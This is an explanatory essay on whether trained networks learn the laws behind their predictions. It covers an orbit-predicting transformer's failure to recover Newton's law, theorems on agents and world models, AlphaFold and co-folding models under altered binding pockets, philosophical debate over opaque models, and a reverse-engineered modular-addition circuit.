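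Someone who had only fitted a curve to the old orbit would keep predicting the same circle. After 70 days, the real planet would be at its closest point to the star, on the opposite side from where it started. The curve-fitter would predict a position 69 degrees around the old circle and be wrong by 1.16r, more than the planet's original distance from the star. The new orbit is still an ellipse, as Kepler said, but knowing that isn't enough to work out which ellipse a heavier star produces. A curve-fitter would have to watch the planet for a while and fit again. Newton's law can be used to calculate the new orbit in advance, because it covers what happens when someone intervenes on the star's mass.

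### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The shapes of the orbits followed those of known planets around other stars, and the stars had between half and five times the sun's mass. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny. The researchers recorded the coordinates of the star and planets every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest.

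The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, read a sequence of tokens (symbols from a fixed list) and predict the next one. To turn coordinates into tokens, the researchers divided each axis into 7,000 bins covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (one AU is the distance from the earth to the sun). The training set contained 20 billion tokens.

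On solar systems outside the training set, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. Even a hundred steps ahead, the network's mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved. However, these test systems came from the same simulator, with the same settings, as the training systems, so they test the network only under familiar conditions.

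### The inductive bias probe

To find out what kind of rule their network had learned, Vafa and colleagues started from the no-free-lunch theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that if any rule at all could have produced the data, no learning method does better on average than any other. A method that learns well from a few examples must therefore favour some rules over others. If the orbit network had learned Newtonian mechanics, then after a little training on a new quantity it should favour rules based on the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies).

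The inductive bias probe measures this tendency. Unlike ordinary probes, it doesn't read a network's activations. It works in five steps.

1. Make up 100 small data sets. Each has 100 examples that pair a stretch of orbit with a number, and the number is always some weighted sum of the quantities in the state.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each data set. Fine-tuning means continuing a trained network's training on a new task.
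3. Give all 100 copies the same new orbits and record their predictions.
4. For each pair of orbits, measure how far apart the predictions are, averaged over the copies.
5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that gets the true state as its input, and compare the results.

For two orbits i and j, and with mₖ(i) for the prediction that copy k makes for orbit i, step 4 calculates

average over k of (mₖ(i) − mₖ(j))²

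If the two orbits are in almost the same state, the oracle's predictions for them will be close together, and so should the network's. If the states are very different, both sets of predictions should usually be far apart. The orbit network instead gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. Next they fine-tuned it to predict only the strength of the force, using 10,000 simulated systems. To see what law the predictions followed, they ran symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of 1,000 predictions.

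| Sample | Formula found |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three of them don't contain the distance at all. When the researchers ran the same search on an oracle's predictions, it returned m₁m₂/r² all five times.

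Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample, which goes a little further than the experiment supports. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and a program that must return some formula will return a different one each time if the numbers follow no simple formula. It is safer to conclude that the network's force predictions don't follow any simple law.

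The oracle also had more information than the network. It received the masses, but the network had to work them out from positions, and a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. A planet twice as heavy is pulled with twice the force but also needs twice the force to accelerate, so it moves the same way. The planet also pulls on its star, but even Jupiter moves the sun by only about 0.005 AU, which is less than the width of a bin. The researchers partly compensated by putting two labelled points from every test orbit into the fine-tuning data, which is enough to fix the constant m₁m₂ for that orbit and leaves only the dependence on distance to work out. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, whose movements do reveal both masses. For this network, the search returned F ∝ m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong.

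The probe gave a similar result for networks trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Their top-ranked next move was legal more than 99 per cent of the time, but after fine-tuning they tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while an untrained transformer scored 0.84. Yet the Othello training helped with new questions about the board. After fine-tuning, the trained transformer correctly predicted whether black or white had more tiles 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the untrained one. A network can therefore score poorly on the probe and still have learned a good deal about the board.

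### Kepler's network and Newton's network

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the orbit network's failure partly to its 7,000 bins. The network, a transformer, represents each bin by a list of numbers called an embedding, which starts out random. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space, but their embeddings are initially no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the axis, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues trained a probe to read coordinates from the embeddings of the network that Vafa's team had published. The probe reached an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. The network cannot calculate r or 1/r² without accurate positions. Liu and colleagues concede that the network might store a better map in a form that the probe, which computes a weighted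 sum, cannot read. The network's accurate forecasts suggest that it recovers at least some of the lost detail.

In a simpler experiment, with points that swing back and forth along a line, the error in the map followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

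The coordinates can instead be fed in as ordinary numbers, but Vafa and colleagues found that this worked worse than bins. Liu and colleagues found that this was because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next one, so small errors pile up. The predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than bins at every size of training set they tried.

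This network still didn't learn the force. What made the difference was its context length, the number of past positions it could use. Newton's law needs very few of them. If x is the planet's position and Δt a short time step, then

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now, as long as the star stays the same. Two positions are enough to predict the next one. When Liu and colleagues cut the context length to 2, a probe could read the force from the network's activations with an R² of about 0.999. With a context length of 100 it managed only about 0.9. For the size and shape of the ellipse, the results were the other way around, with an R² of about 0.998 at length 100 and about 0.9 at length 2.

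The ellipse-fitting network predicted orbits better. Over long horizons, networks with more context made smaller errors, because a curve through a hundred noisy points averages out the noise, while a rule that works from two points passes each error on to the next step. Training favours whatever predicts familiar orbits best, which is fitting an ellipse. The researchers got a network to learn the force only by withholding the data needed to fit an ellipse. This is a reason to doubt that improving prediction will eventually produce explanation.

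The bins could also have hurt the original network by hiding the effect of the force, which appears in the equation's last term as a slight bend in the path. For the earth, with positions a week apart, this term is about 0.0145 AU, and each bin is about 0.0143 AU wide. Rounding the positions to the nearest bin can erase the bend completely, so a network with these inputs will forecast better from a long stretch of orbit than a short one.

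The short-context network did not learn the whole law of gravitation. Every planet in its training data orbited a star with GM = 1, and two positions are not enough to reveal a different mass, so it too would mispredict orbits around the star of doubled mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces will do better out of distribution, but their experiments with context length measure only forecasts and probe accuracy on orbits like those in training. They also knew to look for the force, which someone studying an unknown law would not.

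Other researchers have recovered the full law by building in more physics. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a graph network on 30 years of trajectories of the sun, the planets and their large moons. Each body is a node in the network, and a learned function calculates a message between each pair of bodies. As *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) explains, the messages correspond to forces, and adding them together corresponds to adding forces in mechanics. Lemos and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the learned function alone and got Newton's law of gravitation. They also recovered the masses of the bodies. However, the designers had supplied Newton's laws of motion, and the network had to find only how the force depends on mass and distance.

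Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call the work on the orbit transformer the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They conclude that researchers must encourage explanatory structure during training and cannot rely on extracting it afterwards. The graph network fits this view, since its designers had set aside a part of it for forces, and the extraction succeeded on that part.

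It is less clear how much weaker guidance toward the right physics helps. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained a similar transformer to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as its next position. Over 128 future steps, the average squared error in position fell from 1.08 to 0.14 square AU, though the results for the plain transformer varied widely between training runs. In a version that predicted positions relative to the star, building in the geometry of pairs of bodies cut the error from 0.20 to 0.06, but the angular momentum of the predicted orbits drifted more than before.

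Christou and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks on 25 force measurements per orbit and scored the direction of the predicted forces, with 1 meaning that every force points the right way. The best of nine versions averaged 0.54 on ordinary orbits and 0.41 when the star's mass doubled. As they acknowledge, the direction of the force at a given position doesn't depend on mass. A network could score 1 just by pointing every force at the star, but none of the nine came close to that score.

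### Two theorems about what agents must learn

Two theorems from Google DeepMind seem at first to rule out a network that predicts orbits so well without the law of gravity. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that performs well enough under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. An agent here is anything that makes decisions to get a good score, and a prediction counts as a decision.

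The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent's decisions switch. In the earlier invented example, low pressure brings a storm with probability 0.6. Suppose a forecaster has washing on the line, with a penalty of 1 for taking it in and 4 for letting it get soaked. She should take it in whenever the chance of a storm is above 0.25. Somebody sets the pressure low, arranges to cancel any storm with probability s, and tells her both facts. The chance of a storm is now 0.6(1 − s), so a perfect forecaster will stop taking in the washing when this drops to 0.25, at s = 7/12. An onlooker who knows the penalties and sees her switch at 7/12 can calculate the chance of a storm when someone sets the pressure low, which is 0.25/(1 − 7/12) = 0.6.

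The theorem makes strong assumptions. The decision must not affect the environment, and the best decision must depend on what the environment is like. The agent must also do well under every "local" intervention, which changes one relevant variable without taking the others into account, and under every random mixture of these interventions. Richens and Everitt let the agent know what has changed, which makes its task easier and their result stronger. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible score, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

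No evidence suggests that the orbit network is close to this robust. Its R² of 0.9999 comes from solar systems like those it trained on, and the theorem doesn't let us infer anything from that. The theorem does imply that a network without an approximate causal model must do badly after some intervention. Doubling the star's mass would be a good one to try.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about agents that act on their environment to reach goals. By a world model they mean an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Suppose that for every goal made up of at most n sub-goals, the agent succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. Then anyone can estimate P from the agent's choices alone, by offering it either-or goals and seeing which option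 it pursues. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.075 of the true value. The environment must have finitely many states and fixed rules, the agent must see all of it, and every state must be reachable from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. The original paper proves that an agent need not have learned anything about P if all its goals concern the next step.

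This theorem does not apply to the orbit network, which takes no actions and has no goals. Even if it did, it would only imply that the network has a world model, which here means a model that accurately predicts the next state. The orbit network already does that for the solar systems it has learned, and so do Kepler's ellipses. The theorem doesn't require the model to contain a force or to predict what would happen if the star were heavier.

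Both theorems concern what an agent's behaviour reveals. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their proof does not show whether the agent uses a world model to plan. Richens and Everitt hope that people will be able to extract readable causal models from capable systems, and they have done so for simulated environments with two hidden variables. Richens and colleagues later extracted a list of transition probabilities for an environment with 20 states. That list is easy to read, but one for a realistic environment might need as much explaining as the network did.

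### What a failed transfer can prove

Vafa and colleagues tested their network by fine-tuning it, but fine-tuning can fail even when a network has already learned a good model of the world. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a network on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The network saw the cities only as code numbers, but it developed a recognisable internal map of the world. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on questions about them. After fine-tuning on distances, it could answer distance questions about the new cities but no other kind. Whenever the fine-tuning data included distances, a probe that worked well for the old cities misplaced the new ones, with errors almost ten times as large as when the data did not include distances. A network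 trained on all the cities from the start placed the invented ones as accurately as the real ones.

So a network can have a good map and still fail to add new cities to it. The parallel with the orbits isn't exact, because Park added new places, while Vafa and colleagues asked a new question about familiar kinds of orbit. Fine-tuning on angles also worked much better than on distances. Still, Park's result makes it hard to conclude directly from a failed transfer that a network lacks a map or a law.

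Vafa and colleagues' own paper has an even clearer example. They gave three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and asked for the remaining values without saying that they were forces. Most of the answers were poor, and symbolic regression did not find Newton's law in them. All three models could have written out Newton's law if asked, so not knowing the formula can't explain their poor answers.

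The orbit network may therefore still contain some trace of the force law, despite the failed transfer. But the failure shows that ordinary fine-tuning could not use any such trace, which is most of what matters to someone who wants to apply the law to new cases. A more direct test would leave out the fine-tuning. Researchers could double the star's mass partway through a simulated sequence and let the network continue predicting. If the positions are precise enough and close enough together in time, the new pull can be calculated from the next three using a rule based on force, while a rule that fits one ellipse to the whole history will keep giving wrong predictions for much longer.

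## Protein structures predicted without a theory of folding

Newton's law lets a physicist calculate an orbit from a handful of numbers, but biologists have no comparably short law for calculating a protein's shape. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred of them, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle because it folds around a small pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule. Measuring a shape is slow and expensive because researchers usually have to purify the protein, grow crystals of it and work out the atoms' positions from how the crystals scatter X-rays.

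AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. The 2020 version, AlphaFold 2, did this so accurately that its creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Scientists still disagree about whether AlphaFold and its successors have learned any of the physics that makes proteins fold. They can't settle this by looking for a one-line law, as Vafa's team did with the orbit network, so they have had to devise other tests.

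### What goes in and what comes out

AlphaFold 2 starts from the protein's amino-acid sequence and a multiple sequence alignment, a table that lines up the sequences of related proteins from different organisms. Users can also supply up to four templates, which are known structures of related proteins. AlphaFold 2 outputs a position for each atom and scores for how far to trust the prediction. One of these scores, pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100. Above 70, the protein's backbone is usually right, and above 90, the whole structure is very likely to agree closely with experiment.

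The alignment carries information about shape because of evolution. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) explains that if two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can create selective pressure for the other to change too. In an invented alignment of 1,000 sequences, positions 20 and 90 each have a positive charge in half the sequences and a negative charge in the other half. If the two positions varied independently, they would have opposite charges in about 500 sequences. If they have opposite charges in 900, they probably touch, even though they are 70 places apart along the chain. Enough pairs like this reveal much of the protein's shape.

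Working out a protein's shape from correlated mutations means inferring a cause from its effect, like working out the height of a flagpole from its shadow. The proteins in the family share a shape, and that shape affected which pairs of mutations survived. The correlations cannot make a protein fold, because its relatives in other species exert no force on it.

Knowing what shape a protein has is different from knowing why it has that shape and how it gets there. The usual explanation for the shape, from the biochemist Christian Anfinsen, is that the chain settles into the one with the lowest free energy, which depends on the sequence and on where the atoms are. Predicting shapes from this principle requires an accurate way to calculate the energy and a way to find the shape that minimises it, and both are hard. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would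 be 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A real chain cannot try them all. A theory of folding would describe the route it takes to its final shape, but AlphaFold outputs only the final shape.

### Accuracy from 2020 to 2026

Every two years since 1994, research groups have competed in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have not yet made public. The main score for single proteins, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the predicted backbone matches the measured one. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 2 brought the median for the best predictions above 90 in 2020. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* puts the accuracy of the version released in 2021 at almost 90 per cent, up from at most 60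 per cent for earlier systems.

Scores for single proteins rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most predictions now agree with the measured structures as well as experimental error allows, and some have helped experimenters correct small mistakes. Groups of proteins that bind together are harder to predict. Antibodies bound to their targets are especially difficult, probably because the alignments contain no evolutionary information about how the two molecules fit together. RNA structures are harder still, and almost all predictions in 2024 were poor unless a related structure was available as a template.

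The most recent CASP took place in Rome in November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects the best of their candidate structures.

The number of predicted structures has also grown. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reports more than 200 million proteins in AlphaFold's public database, which this year gained almost two million predicted complexes. An atlas from the research organisation Biohub (2026) has 1.1 billion predicted structures.

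Drug designers need to know how a protein binds a small molecule, or ligand. Newer networks called co-folding models predict the structure of the two together. Their accuracy depends heavily on the training data. Inc. Russia describes a project that trained the co-folding model OpenFold3 further on 20,167 confidential structures from five drug companies. After this training, the model made highly accurate predictions for more than half of 1,056 test structures, up from about a third. The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap* reports a claim by Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, that its system doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on complexes very different from those in the training data.

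### Recognising a good structure

AlphaFold 2 needs the alignment to predict accurately, but Roney and Ovchinnikov proposed that it has learned something like Anfinsen's energy as well as how to use evolutionary correlations. On their hypothesis, the alignment solves the search problem by getting AlphaFold close to the right shape, which it then refines using the learned energy function.

To test this, they took the alignment away and gave AlphaFold a sequence together with a decoy, a candidate structure that might be nearly right or badly wrong. They supplied the decoy as a template, but deleted its amino-acid sequence and most of its side chains so that these could not reveal which protein it came from. If AlphaFold had learned an energy function that works without the alignment, it should be more confident about better decoys. They scored each decoy by multiplying three numbers:

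score = pLDDT × pTM × similarity of the output to the decoy

The pTM is a second confidence score. The last factor is included because AlphaFold may change the decoy, and its confidence scores apply to the changed version. With invented values between 0 and 1, a good decoy might score 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 0.73, and a bad one 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70, or 0.21.

The test covered 133 proteins, with thousands of decoys each. The rank correlation between AlphaFold's score for a decoy and the decoy's true quality averaged 0.925, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. The figure was 0.760 for Rosetta, a program whose energy function scientists designed by hand, and 0.831 for a network trained specifically to judge structures. AlphaFold also beat every entrant in the 2020 CASP contest for judging structures, which used a new set of proteins.

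Without an alignment or a decoy, AlphaFold predicted the structures of the 133 proteins poorly, averaging 0.408 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It could therefore recognise good structures that it could not find, as the hypothesis predicts. This result also counts against the simplest alternative, that AlphaFold had memorised each protein's structure and could reproduce it from the sequence. Roney and Ovchinnikov then linked two copies of AlphaFold, one to propose structures and the other to score them. This wider search clearly improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins.

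Recognising good structures is hard even for capable systems. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested general-purpose coding agents, which predicted structures reasonably well with access to databases and much worse without them. When the agents had to choose between their own attempts, they did barely better than chance.

But Roney and Ovchinnikov say they use the word "energy" loosely, to mean a function whose best value is near the true structure and which generally tracks how likely the protein is to adopt a given shape. A function could do this by measuring how closely a structure resembles natural proteins, without representing electric charge or any other force. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that many incompatible mechanisms can fit the same observations, so predictive success alone does not show that a model has found the right one. Telling such mechanisms apart requires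 changing the protein in a way that evolution did not.

### Rebuilding the binding site

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) made such changes in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, which tested four co-folding models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 predicts the ligand's position correctly more than 93 per cent of the time when given the binding site. AutoDock Vina, a traditional physics-based program, is right about 60 per cent of the time. A model could therefore predict better than a physics-based program even if it had learned no physics.

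Masters and colleagues' main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the protein's binding pocket help to hold it. The researchers replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP, either with glycine, which has almost no side chain; with phenylalanine, which is bulky and would fill the pocket; or with amino acids as different as possible from the originals in size and polarity. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

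| Change to the pocket | Time bound in simulation | Where the four models put ATP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | Close to its measured position |
| All glycine | 42% | Almost the same position |
| All phenylalanine | 0% | Fully inside the pocket in two models, shifted but still nearby in the others |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% | Still in the original site, in much the same position |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because ATP still binds 42 per cent of the time in the simulation, not much less than in the natural pocket. The other two changes provide much stronger evidence. Several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

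CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they could have memorised it. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the protein MEK1, in a complex that was not in the data. Three of the models again put the ligand in nearly the same place after every change, while RoseTTAFold had misplaced it even before the changes. The researchers then made the same three kinds of change to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Where its confidence was above 80, it placed the ligand correctly in 78 per cent of the unaltered complexes. After the changes, it still put the ligand in that position in 42 to 52 per cent of cases.

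Changing the ligand gave more mixed results. When the researchers replaced ATP's negatively charged end with up to three positively charged groups, the simulations never reproduced the original binding. Two of the models hardly moved the molecule, while AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out of the site once it had all three groups. The researchers also added methyl groups to glucose, which should gradually stop it binding to its protein. Chai-1 moved the glucose away after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues count as the expected response. But in their simulations, glucose with one methyl group still binds 81 per cent of the time, and binding collapses only with the second, so Chai-1 may have overestimated the effect of the first.

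A co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere, so placing it in a ruined pocket is not quite the same as predicting that it binds. The model could still give that placement a low confidence score, but AlphaFold 3 often gave a high one.

Masters and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the failures. A search for related proteins is likely to return the same relatives even after 11 amino acids are changed. The model then gets almost the same alignment and templates as for the original protein, so it makes almost the same prediction.

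These results don't refute Roney and Ovchinnikov, who tested AlphaFold 2 without an alignment and on whole proteins rather than ligands. A network could have learned in general which shapes suit which sequences and still not use this information when the alignment strongly favors a familiar answer. But the binding-site tests show that the newer models can't be relied on to predict the effects of an intervention, which people designing drugs or studying harmful mutations often need to know.

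Tests of newly designed proteins are also encouraging. Biohub trained a language model on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, hoping it would learn the rules by which proteins fold and interact. Its researchers used a structure predictor built on this model to design proteins that bind five targets important in cancer and immunology. The designs bound strongly in the laboratory and had little similarity to known sequences. This is better evidence of generalisation than a high score on natural proteins, but the researchers were looking for designs that bind, whereas Masters and colleagues were looking for cases where binding should fail. A model biased towards predicting binding could do well at the first task and badly at the second.

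For many purposes an accurate shape is enough. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* notes that researchers who searched for new ligands using AlphaFold 2's structures found about as many as those who used measured structures, and that the ligands were of similar quality.

### Sullivan's case for opaque models

Nobody can yet read AlphaFold's weights and say how it gets from sequence to shape. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that not knowing how a model works does not by itself prevent scientists from using it to understand a phenomenon. In her view, the usual obstacle is link uncertainty, the lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

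She begins with a toy model, one that deliberately leaves out most of reality. Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether cities could become racially segregated without institutional racism. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stayed only if at least three of them matched it. After enough moves, the board became segregated, even though the rule let a coin stay when most of its neighbours were of the other kind.

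This gives a how-possibly explanation, which describes how something could come about without establishing that it did. To explain why actual cities are segregated, researchers also need evidence that people move for this reason. Limited evidence of this kind appeared only in the 1990s, two decades after Schelling published the model. The rules on the board had not changed, so the explanation did not improve through better knowledge of the model.

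It also doesn't matter whether someone runs Schelling's model with coins or on a computer, or which programming language they use. Sullivan makes the same point about a climate model that needs to calculate factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. There are several ways to program this, and a climate scientist doesn't need to know which one the model uses. But Sullivan accepts that if all we knew about Schelling's model were that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out, it would explain nothing. She thinks neural networks are not that opaque, because their builders know how they trained them and can check roughly which parts of an input matter most.

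She then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One detects melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already have plenty of evidence connecting the appearance of a mole with cancer, so the network can help them understand why certain moles need attention.
- Deep Patient predicts 78 medical problems from health records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, so it is a source of hypotheses about disease more than an explanation of it.
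- A third network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight one 91 per cent of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but many of the features it used were matters of grooming and of how people pose for dating profiles.

Sullivan argues that the networks differ in how much they help us understand, and that since they are equally opaque, the difference must come from the evidence linking each network to the phenomenon it models.

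Thanks to CASP, the evidence that AlphaFold's predicted structures match real ones is about as good as such evidence gets. A biologist can use a predicted pocket to understand why a protein binds one molecule and not another, much as she would use a measured one, without knowing anything about the network's weights. There is far less evidence connecting AlphaFold's internal calculations to the forces that fold a protein. Roney and Ovchinnikov's results support this connection a little, and those of Masters and colleagues count against it for binding.

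In a later paper, *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan argues that a model doesn't have to resemble what it represents. A photograph with inverted colours contains the same information about a face as an ordinary one, provided the viewer knows to invert them back. The rule for interpreting AlphaFold's output is obvious, because the numbers are the positions of atoms. No one has a comparable rule for most of the numbers inside the network, and Sullivan grants that opacity may start to matter here.

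### What the critics want to know

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart agree with Sullivan that the link matters but, unlike her, think that understanding the model matters too. They argue that her three examples cannot show otherwise, because comparing equally opaque networks does not reveal what would happen if one of them were less opaque. They also reject the comparison with factorials. The climate scientist knows exactly what a factorial is, however the computer calculates it, but nobody can write down the function that a trained network computes. Finally, they argue that predicting a disease from health records does not show how the disease might arise.

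This last objection applies especially to AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and those of related proteins. A protein can't use its relatives' sequences to fold, so AlphaFold's method doesn't describe even a possible way of folding. The coins in Schelling's model are at least moved by a rule that people might follow.

Räz and Beisbart mainly argue that a network can predict well for the wrong reasons, and that to rule this out we need to know what it relies on and why it generalises. They agree with Sullivan that opaque models can suggest hypotheses, but they ask for more before saying that such a model explains why something happens. They also deny that understanding a model and reducing link uncertainty are separate tasks. The work on proteins suggests that they are right. Masters and colleagues suspect that a ruined pocket leaves the alignment almost unchanged.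 If so, biologists can use this fact about how the models work to judge when the link to real binding is likely to break. Still, Masters and colleagues found the problem without decoding any weights. How much of a network people must understand depends on what they want to use it for, and Räz and Beisbart's demand applies most strongly to anyone who hopes to learn about folding by explaining the network itself.

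Jensen thinks that Sullivan credits machine-learning models with too much explanatory power. She compares them to phenomenological models, which, like Kepler's ellipses, capture a regularity without describing what produces it. Scientists using such a model do not know the causal mechanism behind the dependency it has found. Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty" rather than link uncertainty, because the model already has a solid connection to the data.

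Jensen's description fits AlphaFold better than the comparison with Schelling's board does, because the board offers a possible mechanism that needs evidence, while AlphaFold has excellent evidence but no mechanism. On her view, AlphaFold gives biologists a very reliable regularity to explain, and they have to study proteins as well as the network to explain it. Some of that research predates AlphaFold. Evolutionary biologists already knew why amino acids that touch tend to change together, which explains why alignments are informative and therefore why the prediction works. It doesn't explain how the chain folds.

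Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare machine-learning models to phenomenological ones, and argue that people build them with little regard for the field's theories. This is only partly true of AlphaFold 2. Its designers supplied alignments of related sequences because they knew that evolution leaves traces of a protein's shape there, and they added special treatment of amino acids and chemical bonds. AlphaFold 3 fits the claim better. Its designers removed much of that special treatment and relied less on alignments, which let them train it on a wider range of molecules. It predicts single proteins slightly better than AlphaFold 2, but it is also the model that kept predicting ATP in a pocket that could no longer hold it.

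## A small network whose arithmetic was reverse-engineered

Researchers have worked out almost completely how one network, much smaller than AlphaFold, does modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts three hours, it ends at 1, because the hours start again after 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained the network to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). Given 50 and 80, it should answer 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. Mathematicians write this as 50 + 80 = 17 (mod 113).

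A programmer could write this calculation in one line. Since everyone knows the right answers, the only open question is how the network computes them.

### Adding by turning

The network is a one-layer transformer that reads three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. It replaces each token with an embedding of 128 numbers. Four attention heads, which carry information between tokens, then bring a and b together at the equals sign. The result passes through 512 simple units, and a last set of weights turns their activations into 113 scores, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest score.

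Nanda and colleagues found that training had arranged the numbers around circles, although angles were not part of the network's design. On a circle with frequency k, moving from one number to the next is a turn of w = 2πk/113 radians, or k/113 of a full circle. The network then adds in four steps.

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the units combine these to get the cosine and sine of the sum:

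   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The last weights compare the result with every possible answer c, using a similar identity:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

4. The network adds up these cosines over several frequencies:

   score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For every k, this happens when c equals a + b on the 113-hour clock.

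With k = 1, the number 50 is at 159.3 degrees and 80 is at 254.9 degrees. These angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the position of 17. But 18 is only 3.2 degrees further on, so its score is 0.998, against 1.00 for the right answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network needs several circles because a single one also gives neighbouring answers high scores. On the circle with k = 40, one step is a turn of 127 degrees, so 17 and 18 are far apart.

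| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 40 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 18 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.39 |
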